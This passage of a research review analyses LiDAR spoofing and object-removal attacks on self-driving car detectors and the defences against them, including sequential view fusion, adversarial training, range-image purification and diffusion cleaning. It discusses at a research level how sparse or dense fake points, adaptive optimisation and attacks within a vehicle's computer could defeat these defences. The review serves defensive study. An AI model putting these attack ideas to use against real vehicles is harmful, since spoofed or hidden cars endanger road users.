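The claim about scattered pixels depends on how the attacker makes the fake. In a short version of the paper, Sun and colleagues compare a distant car that returns 43 points with a near one that returns 1,680. If an attacker moves the 43 points to the near car's position, they spread over roughly the near car's outline, where only about one pixel in 39 records the fake car's distance and the rest show the background.

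*Exorcising ''Wraith''* offers some support from a comparison of 1,000 real KITTI cars with 1,000 forged ones. The number of points per cubic metre of the box fell with distance for real cars but not for forged ones. Partly hidden real cars did not fit this pattern, but a range image could separate many of them from forged cars. The visible part of a hidden car still fills neighbouring pixels, whereas a patch copied from a car at 18 metres and moved to 6 metres becomes three times as wide and high in the image, so its points fill only one in nine of the pixels it spans.

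An attacker limited to 200 points can avoid gaps only by forging a patch much smaller than a car. With readings every 0.2 degrees and rows 0.4 degrees apart, 200 neighbouring pixels cover about 4 by 4 degrees, or a 42-centimetre square at 6 metres. Only the absence of the rest of the car would reveal such a patch as a fake.

### Adding range-view features was not enough

Sun and colleagues first tested two existing designs that combine the range view with another view. The first, MV3D, normally uses a camera image, a range image and a bird's-eye map. Sun and colleagues left out the camera image and rebuilt the rest around PointPillars, with a standard image network for the range image. The second, MVF, groups the points once into pillars and once into narrow wedges as seen from the sensor, then combines the two sets of features.

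They trained both detectors on KITTI and attacked them with the same fakes as before. The attack succeeded about as often as it had against ordinary PointPillars.

To find out why, they set the range-view features to zero in the trained networks. Average precision fell only slightly, so they concluded that the bird's-eye or 3D features dominated the decision. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary scans, so it is indirect evidence about behaviour under attack. The result is still consistent with the attacks' high success rates.

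The result also makes sense given the training data. Ordinary KITTI scans contain no forged cars, so training doesn't penalise a network for ignoring the evidence against a fake. MVF did raise AP on KITTI's hard cars, many of them heavily occluded, from 72.09 to 75.72, and the range view may have helped it find cars behind other objects. But a detector can get better at accepting partly hidden cars without learning to reject a partial car with nothing in front of it, because the training data contains no such examples.

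### Sequential view fusion

The team then designed sequential view fusion (SVF), which forces the range view into the decision. A segmentation network, based on an existing design called LU-Net, reads the range image and gives each pixel a score for how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. The software attaches that score to the corresponding 3D point:

$$(x,\,y,\,z,\,i)\;\longrightarrow\;(x,\,y,\,z,\,i,\,s_{rc})$$

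Here i is the intensity of the return and s_rc is the score of the pixel in row r and column c. An ordinary detector, either PointPillars or PointRCNN, then processes the extended points. Sun and colleagues chose segmentation for the first stage because range-view networks had been much better at labelling points than at predicting bounding boxes.

The segmentation network uses only the range image, so bird's-eye features can't substitute for it. Its score is also very useful for locating cars, which encourages the detector to rely on it. If a forged point has the right position for a car but a score near zero, the detector receives conflicting evidence.

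| Detector | Easy AP | Moderate AP | Hard AP | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 86.56 | 76.87 | 72.09 | around 80% |
| MV3D with PointPillars | 85.67 | 77.12 | 71.65 | similar to PointPillars |
| MVF with PointPillars | 86.77 | 79.15 | 75.72 | similar to PointPillars |
| SVF with PointPillars | 85.93 | 74.12 | 70.19 | around 2.3% |
| PointRCNN | 88.80 | 78.58 | 77.64 | around 80% |
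| SVF with PointRCNN | 88.12 | 76.56 | 74.81 | around 2.3% |

Even with 200 false points, the attack succeeded less than 4.5 per cent of the time against either SVF detector. The effect is large and appears in two quite different detectors.

This approach lowers AP by 2 to 3 points on moderate and hard cars. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to training the two networks one after the other. The segmentation scores are distributed differently on the training scans than on new ones, so the detector learns from scores that don't quite match those it receives later. They think better training could recover the loss. They checked the additional missed cars and found none close in front of the vehicle, though missing a distant car can still matter at motorway speeds.

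Setting the scores to zero reduced SVF's AP more than removing the range-view features reduced the AP of MV3D and MVF. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a score of zero marks a point as not belonging to a vehicle, which is false for every real car. The drop does show that SVF uses the scores, and it suggests a new way to hide a car, since anything that lowers the scores on a real car could make SVF miss it.

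These results don't show that SVF has learned the rules of occlusion. The segmentation network might simply give low scores to a few near pixels surrounded by road, which would be enough to stop the fakes in this experiment. Inserting half a car at full density with nothing in front of it would help test this, because a network that had learned only to give low scores to points with gaps between them would accept it. Zhang and colleagues already have suitable material in ATLAS, because their fakes are copies of real cars, some of which were partly hidden when the sensor scanned them.

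### An adaptive attack with two controls

Sun and colleagues could not test SVF directly against Adv-LiDAR, the white-box attack on Apollo, because that would have required retraining Apollo's network. Instead, they fed patterns that had fooled Apollo 5.0 to the segmentation network alone. The average score of the false points stayed below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

They then designed an attack for someone who knows how SVF works. For a recorded scan X and a pattern V of false points, it amounts to solving

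$$\max_{\theta,\tau}\;\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{p\in V}s\left(p\,;\;X\odot H(\theta,\tau)V\right)$$

where H rotates the pattern around the sensor by θ and moves it nearer or farther by τ, ⊙ merges it with the scan in the range image, and s is the segmentation score. No pattern reached an average of 0.2. Sun and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't break SVF.

That conclusion is too strong, because rotating a pattern around the sensor only slides it sideways in the range image, and a convolutional network responds to the same pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Rotation changes the background but not the gaps between the false points. The attack also can't rearrange individual points, so the attacker can substantially change the pattern only by changing its distance.

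The comparison with 0.73 also overstates the defence's strength, because 0.73 is an average over real vehicles, and distant or mostly hidden ones probably score lower. A useful detector has to accept some of those, so a fake needs to match only the lowest-scoring vehicles that SVF still reports. The adaptive test measured only the segmentation scores, not how often the complete detector reported a fake.

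A more demanding test would let the attacker choose a set S of laser rays and a separate distance for each:

$$\max_{S,\,\{r_j\}}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}s_j(R')+\lambda\,C(R')\qquad\text{subject to } |S|\le 200,\ \text{width}(S)\le 10^\circ$$

R′ is the altered range image, C is the detector's confidence in the fake car, and λ is the weight on that confidence. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker much the same freedom against PointPillars and SECOND, but nobody seems to have tried it on SVF. Until someone does, the 2.3 per cent figure is good evidence that SVF stops attackers who don't know about it, and the adaptive result adds little.

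### A fake behind a real car

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* appears to contain the only published retest of SVF. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt SVF with PointPillars and confirmed that it stops most simple fakes close in front of the vehicle, but 90.3 per cent of otherwise successful frustum attacks still worked.

They explain that false points in line with a real car are consistent with the front view. The way SVF assigns scores to points probably makes this problem worse. For example, a real car at 25 metres and a false point at 32 metres may fall into the same pixel. If the image keeps the nearer distance, as range images usually do, the segmentation network correctly gives the pixel a high vehicle score. The software then copies that score to every point in the pixel, so the false point gets a high vehicle score too.

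A sensor that reports one return per laser beam could not record both points. The false return would have to replace the real one, leaving a 32-metre pixel in the middle of a car 25 metres away. SVF might score that pixel differently, so the 90.3 per cent figure may be too high for such a sensor. An easy fix to try would be giving a low score to any point well behind the distance stored in its pixel, although sensors that report two returns per beam sometimes record real points there.

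*Exorcising ''Wraith''* could have provided a second retest of SVF but excluded the defence because it requires retraining the whole detector. The paper estimates from the detectors' ordinary training times that this would take between 1.2 and 5 hours, compared with less than an hour for its own add-on network. It acknowledges that most companies developing self-driving cars could manage the extra training time. It also groups SVF with methods that remove suspicious points, but SVF keeps every point and only adds a score. The two defences could work together, since the add-on network judges boxes after SVF has drawn them, but the paper leaves that to future work.

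### When the attacker can add thousands of points

Sun and colleagues limit their claim to the lasers available at the time, and Sato and colleagues have since injected enough points to copy a whole nearby car. A complete fake fills its outline in the range image and blocks the view of the road behind it, so the range view of a single scan offers no evidence that it is fake.

SVF could still be useful on newer sensors. In Sato and colleagues' tests, a hundred or so false points got past pulse fingerprints. If scattered over the outline of a car, they would resemble the fakes that SVF rejected. Sensors that randomise their timing might benefit too. With a random error of 1.5 metres, neighbouring pixels on a fake car would typically differ in range by about 2 metres, whereas those on a real car door differ by centimetres. Both ideas need testing, but they suggest using the range view to supplement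 protection in the sensor, not replace it.

### When the attacker removes a real car

The SVF experiments tested only added cars. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) gives an attacker the same 200 points, but the attacker uses them to move a real object's returns outside its bounding box. The average KITTI car at 25 to 30 metres produces fewer than 200 returns, so this attacker could often displace every return from a car at that distance, leaving the segmentation network no car pixels to score.

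Partial removal might harm SVF even more than an ordinary detector. The few returns that a laser leaves are scattered among empty or false pixels, and they closely resemble the sparse fakes that SVF gives low scores. With SVF, a detector would therefore probably resist more false cars but miss more real ones, worsening the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues found.

An attacker may not need to disturb the whole car. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* divides the view into slices one degree wide, or about three columns of a 1024-column range image, and attacks the slices that matter most to the detector. Disturbing 30 of these slices reduced PointPillars' recall to zero on the targeted cars, which were 5 to 8 metres away, while random selection required 50 slices to do the same. The most important areas were mainly the car's edges and corners. The experiments used PointPillars and SECOND,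 so they don't show whether a range-view network depends on the same areas.

### Why edited pixels are a different problem

A range-view segmentation network can help defend a detector even though such networks are easy to mislead. Gkillas and colleagues' gradient attack, for example, nearly halved LENet's IoU for cars. The defence can still work because the attacker it faces controls different pixels from those changed in the gradient attack.

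SVF uses the true measurements around a sparse fake to reject it. With sixty false returns, nearly all the surrounding pixels still show the road. But an attacker inside the vehicle's computer can alter every pixel, so no trustworthy neighbours remain. The changes can also be tiny, because the attacker can choose each one to push the network's score in the same direction.

Spoofing and segmentation attacks also have different goals. A spoofer must raise the vehicle score of points on empty road, while any wrong label counts as a success in most segmentation attacks. Relabelling a car's pixels as "road" lowers the IoU for cars but does not create a false car.

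The contrast may come partly from differences in the tests. The gradient attacks adjust every pixel separately, whereas the adaptive attack on SVF could adjust only two parameters. The segmentation network might be less robust than it looked in 2020 against a spoofer who could optimise 200 distances.

SVF may even make hiding a car easier for an attacker who has compromised the software. Small edits to the range image could lower the vehicle scores, and the detector would receive those scores along with unaltered 3D points. An ordinary PointPillars detector doesn't use the range image, so the same edits wouldn't affect it. SVF's original evaluation didn't include this attack, which would be a sensible addition to any future one.

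### Detectors that use only the range view

A detector such as LaserNet or RangeDet would test the original argument most directly because, unlike MV3D and MVF, it can't rely on bird's-eye features. But nobody appears to have published a spoofing experiment on one. Sun and colleagues didn't test LaserNet because it was less accurate than the leading detectors. Range-view detectors have since largely closed that gap, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include one in ATLAS.

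There are reasons to expect either result. The background pixels that would expose a sparse fake are right next to it in the image, and the detector has no other representation to favour. But it must draw full boxes around partly hidden cars, as PointPillars does, and it can propose a box from every forged pixel. RangeDet's Meta-Kernel, which helps it separate a car from the wall behind, could also lead the network to discount those background pixels.

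The experiment should compare range-view and pillar detectors that find the same number of partly hidden real cars. Otherwise, a range-view detector might appear to resist fakes only because it misses more cars with few LiDAR points, whether real or fake.

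## Training on attacked scans and cleaning range images

SVF protects a detector by changing its design, whereas adversarial training and purification leave the design unchanged. In adversarial training, the network trains on attacked scans with the correct labels. In purification, a separate step cleans each scan before the main network processes it. Chandorkar and colleagues found recent detectors as vulnerable to attack as older ones, so newer detectors need these defences just as much.

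### What adversarial training costs

Ordinary training looks for network weights w that give a low average loss on recorded scans. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has altered each scan x by the worst change δ within the budget:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Approximating the inner maximum with 40 steps of PGD adds 40 forward and backward passes to each training step, which makes training take roughly 41 times as long. A single attack step only doubles the training time, but the network then trains on weaker attacks.

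The benefit also tends to be narrow. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection*, trained PointPillars on simulated bad weather. Training on snow raised its AP on snowy scans from 36.5 to 39.5 but lowered its AP on rainy ones from 36.2 to 35.2. Training on fog lowered its AP on snowy scans to 33.1. These results concern weather rather than attacks, but they illustrate how a network can improve on the changes it was trained on and get worse on others.

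### Detectors trained on moved, deleted and added points

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried adversarial training on all eight detectors in their study. For the attack that moves points, they limited the shifts to 5 centimetres in training and 10 centimetres in testing. To save time, they used only one attack step per training scan. If they kept the step size of ε/30 from their tests, each training shift was less than 2 millimetres.

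They also devised a variant, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), because ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean scans. BAFT trains on both the clean and the attacked version of a scan and gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss. It first converts the two losses into shares p that add up to 1, with the smaller loss getting the larger share. Each version's weight is then proportional to

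$$-(1-p)^{2}\log p+0.5$$

For example, if the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the attacked scan gets 70 per cent of the weight.

The table gives mAP on KITTI for five of the detectors, with points moved by up to 10 centimetres in the attacked scans.

| Detector | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked | BAFT, clean | BAFT, attacked |
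|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 49.3 | 65.6 | 85.0 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| PDV | 75.9 | 46.8 | 71.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 35.4 | 73.3 | 60.5 | 75.2 | 67.5 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 4.9 | 64.7 | 47.2 | 65.2 | 44.9 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 10.5 | 70.9 | 38.4 | 72.3 | 35.2 |

The results for SECOND and PDV after adversarial training are weak evidence of robustness. SECOND scored 19 points higher on attacked scans than on clean ones, probably because the attack computes its shifts from the true boxes. The pattern of shifts therefore contains clues about where the objects are, and a network trained on such patterns can learn to use them. Testing the retrained detectors on shifts computed from a different network would be more informative.

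PointPillars' recovery from 4.9 to 47.2 is more believable, and its score on clean scans fell by only 2.5 points. But the detector still lost more than a quarter of its clean score under attack, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan don't say whether they recomputed the attack against each retrained network.

Training helped less against deleted points. PointPillars' attacked score rose from 43.8 to 45.9 with adversarial training and to 50.4 with BAFT. BAFT on deleted points also raised the clean score of all eight detectors, so it may be worth using purely as data augmentation. Training on added points greatly worsened the two detectors that process individual points. PointRCNN's clean score fell from 72.6 to 36.9 and its attacked score from 56.8 to 30.4. BAFT reduced the damage but left both scores below the ordinary detector's.

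### Training on forged cars

Sun and colleagues point out that adversarial training in the strict sense doesn't apply to forged cars because, unlike a 10-centimetre shift, a forged car has no norm limit within which to search for the worst case. When they instead added forged cars to the training scans, the attack still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, and accuracy on hard-to-detect cars fell.

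The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the retrained detectors. They reused patterns with the same number of points as those in training, which should have been the easiest case for the defence.

The training task may have been close to impossible for these detectors, because the object that hides part of a real car can be several metres away from it in 3D. The two are adjacent in a range image, so a range-view network might learn to tell real cars from forged ones using the same examples. Nobody appears to have trained SVF, LaserNet or RangeDet on forged cars, although the experiment would need fairly few resources.

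### Retraining RangeNet++

Zhou and colleagues made two changes to RangeNet++. First, they added information about the shape of the surface to each pixel. A pixel and its neighbours above, below, left and right define four small triangles, and the cosines of the six angles between the triangles' normals are added to the pixel's usual five values, for a total of eleven. Second, they added attacked range images to the training set.

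Their attack blurs the image, and a fraction α between 0 and 1 sets how far each pixel moves towards its neighbours' average. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a car stores 20 metres, as do five of its eight neighbours, and the other three show a wall at 30. The neighbours' average is 23.75 metres, which is 3.75 more than the pixel's own value, so an α of 0.4 moves the pixel back by 1.5 metres.

| Version | mIoU before attack | mIoU after attack |
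|---|---|---|
| RangeNet++ | 40.7 | 27.0 |
| With surface shape | 41.2 | 31.7 |
| With surface shape and attacked training images | 40.5 | 40.1 |

The full version lost almost nothing, with its IoU for cars falling only from 80.2 to 79.8. But the same formula generated both the training and test images, and it does not depend on the network under attack. RangeNet++ had learned to label images blurred in one particular way. The experiment does not show whether retraining protects against an attacker who uses the retrained network's gradients.

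### A purifier made from five solver steps

Gkillas and colleagues designed DU-AP, short for deep unrolled adversarial purification, to clean range images before segmentation. Let Y be the attacked image and X the cleaned one. The method starts from the problem

$$\min_X\;\frac12\lVert Y-X\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(X)+\mu\lVert\nabla_h X\rVert_F^2$$

The first term keeps X close to the measurements. The last adds up the squared differences between horizontal neighbours, so it favours smooth rows. Minimising that term alone would mostly blur the edges of objects. Two neighbouring pixels on a car door that an attack has pushed 20 centimetres apart add only 0.04 to it, while the edge between a car at 20 metres and a wall at 30 metres adds 100. The middle term, R, is meant to represent what real range images look like, and the network learns it from data instead of using a formula.

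To solve the problem, Gkillas and colleagues introduce a second copy of the image, B, and add a penalty b/2 times the squared difference between B and X. The solver then alternates between two easier steps:

$$X^{k+1}=X^k-\eta\left[(X^k-Y)+b\,(X^k-B^k)+\mu\,P X^k\right],\qquad B^{k+1}=G_\theta(X^{k+1})$$

(The published update uses bB instead of the derivative's b(X − B). That error would push X away from the cleaned copy, and the formula above corrects it.) P is a learned filter that measures roughness along a row, and G is a small convolutional network that removes what looks like adversarial noise. If a pixel is at 20.10 metres and G would put it at 20.02, then with η = 0.5, b = 1 and an otherwise smooth row, the first step moves it to 20.06, halfway between the two.

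DU-AP repeats the two steps five times, whereas an ordinary solver would repeat them until the image stopped changing. Each repetition becomes one layer of a network, and training adjusts the layers' parameters. This technique, called deep unrolling, keeps the network small because most of its structure comes from the solver.

Gkillas and colleagues report that DU-AP has 0.05 million parameters. But the denoiser they describe has five convolutional layers of 64 filters, so it should have about 0.11 million parameters even if all five repetitions share it. Both figures are far smaller than LENet's 4 million or more.

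### How much accuracy the purifier restores

The comparison also includes ATOP, a defence originally developed for photographs, and retraining with Zhou and colleagues' method. ATOP cleans its input with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on attacked examples. The table gives LENet's mIoU at ε = 6 and the share of the lost mIoU that each defence restored.

| Defence | SemanticPOSS | Share restored | SemanticKITTI | Share restored | Added parameters |
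|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.527 | – | 0.647 | – | – |
| Attack, no defence | 0.365 | 0% | 0.469 | 0% | – |
| Retraining | 0.431 | 41% | 0.557 | 49% | none |
| ATOP | 0.445 | 49% | 0.574 | 59% | 5 million |
| DU-AP | 0.460 | 59% | 0.593 | 70% | 0.05 million |

Gkillas and colleagues write that DU-AP restores over 60 per cent of the performance lost to the attack at every attack strength. It restores 69 to 74 per cent on SemanticKITTI but only 57 to 59 per cent on SemanticPOSS. On average, it still outperforms both alternatives, with about a hundredth of ATOP's parameters.

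DU-AP had the higher average, but it protected cars less well than retraining did, a weakness that matters for driving. On SemanticPOSS, DU-AP raised the IoU for cars under attack from 0.417 to 0.547, while retraining raised it to 0.671, almost twice the gain. DU-AP's advantage came from people (0.743, against 0.698 with retraining) and from small objects such as bins (0.304 against 0.122).

Results were much weaker on the demonstration vehicle, which carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin in-vehicle computer. The clean score there is 1 by definition. At ε = 1, the attack reduced it to 0.437 and DU-AP raised it to 0.541. At ε = 3, the attack reduced it to 0.325 and DU-AP raised it to 0.401. DU-AP therefore recovered 18 and 11 per cent of the loss. It beat ATOP (0.501 and 0.387) and retraining (0.461 and 0.357), but the segmentation was still badly damaged.

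Gkillas and colleagues report parameter counts but no processing times, so the claim that DU-AP runs in real time is based on its size. They also don't report scores for clean scans that have passed through DU-AP. A vehicle would run the purifier on every scan, and nearly all scans are unattacked, so even a small drop in those scores could outweigh the benefit on attacked scans.

### Attacks that take the cleaning into account

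The attack in these tests used LENet's gradients and ignored DU-AP. An attacker who knew about the purifier D would look for

$$\max_{|\Delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon}\;L_{seg}\left(f(D(Y+\Delta)),\,Z\right)$$

where f is LENet and Z holds the true labels. This isn't much harder to compute. DU-AP consists of convolutions and simple arithmetic, so gradients pass through it easily. The attacker could also use Square Attack, which did more damage to LENet than PGD did.

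Zhang, Hou and Yuan's tests of simple input changes show how much a defence's measured benefit can depend on whether the attack accounts for it. Rotating each scan by 22.5 degrees before detection raised the share of mAP that PointPillars kept under attack from 7.3 to 59.5 per cent. When the attack took the rotation into account, the share fell back to 7.7 per cent. Rescaling, rounding to the nearest centimetre and dropping 5 per cent of the points were similarly ineffective against an attacker who knew about them. Against the defence that adds random noise, the attack averaged its gradients over many noisy copies, and PointPillars kept 6.8 per cent of its mAP.

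DU-AP may hold up better than a rotation because it tries to undo the change instead of disturbing it. But until someone attacks LENet and DU-AP together, the 59 per cent figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't know the purifier is there. ATOP's result in this comparison has the same limit.

### Cleaning points with diffusion models

Other researchers clean the 3D points with diffusion models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, used this approach for recognising single objects. Cai and colleagues extended it to whole scenes with a method called LiDARPure. It divides the scan into voxels or pillars and deliberately adds noise to the points in each one:

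$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

As t increases, ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. When ᾱ reaches 0.5, a 10-centimetre shift in the original point has shrunk to 7 centimetres, and the added random noise has a standard deviation of 71 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres. A network then removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by a summary of each voxel's or pillar's shape, and this should remove the small shift too.

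Cai and colleagues raised PointPillars' average AP on KITTI cars from 65.5 to 68.0 across 19 kinds of simulated faults and bad weather. The gains were largest in snow (36.5 to 44.6) and rain (36.2 to 43.9), and AP on clean scans barely changed (78.4 to 78.3). Two cleaning methods made for single objects cut clean AP to 54.2 and 59.4 because they discarded distant cars as stray points.

None of the 19 tests used an optimised attack, whether or not the attacker knew about the cleaning. LiDARPure is also slow, taking 1.31 (apparently seconds per scan) with the preferred voxel size on a high-end graphics card. In *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion*, Qu, Mei and colleagues avoid the long chain of steps by teaching the detector itself to remove noise from its internal features. They train it on several types and levels of noise, but this noise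 is not chosen to fool that detector.

*LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to a defence against spoofing. The system first projects the scan onto a sphere around the sensor and removes false points in places that nearer objects should hide. A diffusion model then regenerates the points. On KITTI, this cut attack success rates by 60 per cent, but it is unclear from the published summary whether the attackers could optimise through the cleaning. The projection should work well against false points behind a real car, as in the frustum attack, but it would not remove a fake in clear view, because such a fake hides other points and isn't hidden itself.

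### Provable limits on an attack

A certified defence proves that no attack within a stated budget can change the output, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks were tested. The usual method is randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists several versions for point clouds, including PointGuard, which certifies the classification of a point cloud but not the detection of objects in a scene.

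*COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors against semantic attacks, which change a scene in a structured way, such as by turning or moving an object. This guarantee doesn't cover 60 false returns from a laser. There seems to be no certified defence for a LiDAR-only detector under spoofing. A certificate for small pixel changes wouldn't help, because each false return can change a pixel's range by many metres.

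### Forged cars and missing returns

The same difference in size explains why a purifier that removes small errors can leave a forged car in place. Suppose a dense fake at 6 metres covers 50 pixels in one row of a range image, in front of a wall at 30 metres. In DU-AP's objective, replacing the fake with wall would add ½ × 50 × 24², or 14,400, to the first term. It would reduce the smoothness term by only 2 × 24², or 1,152, before weighting, because the fake is smooth inside and has just two edges. Leaving aside the learned term, the smoothness weight μ would have to exceed 12.5 for removing the fake to lower the objective. A real car at 6 metres gives the same numbers, so that setting would erase real cars as well.

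Sparse false returns are easier to smooth away, because replacing a lone one raises the first term by 288 but lowers the second by 1,152. But a pole 10 centimetres wide at 20 metres also fills only one pixel per row, so smoothing could remove it too. DU-AP improved the IoU for poles under attack from 0.255 to 0.316, so its learned term evidently preserves some thin objects. It is not known whether the term would also preserve scattered false returns, because nobody has tested DU-AP on spoofed scans.

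Sun and colleagues tried two image-cleaning methods on Apollo 5.0's bird's-eye map, using 100 KITTI scans. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, left the fake vehicle in place. ME-Net, which reconstructs the whole map from part of it, removed the fake vehicle but made the detector miss real objects. They considered missing real objects more dangerous than failing to remove the fake one.

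Missing returns may be even worse. If a laser has erased a car, the pixels around the hole show the road and the wall behind the car, so the smoothest fill is more road and wall. The cleaned image would then look normal, and a later check could no longer use the hole as a warning sign.

A diffusion model can partly restore a car when some of its points survive. In simulated snow, LiDARPure generated extra points around the few that remained on a vehicle, but it couldn't restore completely blocked areas. The same step might also add points to a sparse fake object and so help an injection attack. Latent Occupancy Tracking had a similar drawback, since it made removal slightly harder but injection mostly easier. Recovering a fully erased car requires measurements that the range image no longer contains, which is why Yoshida and colleagues' PULSAR-Net works on the sensor's full waveform.
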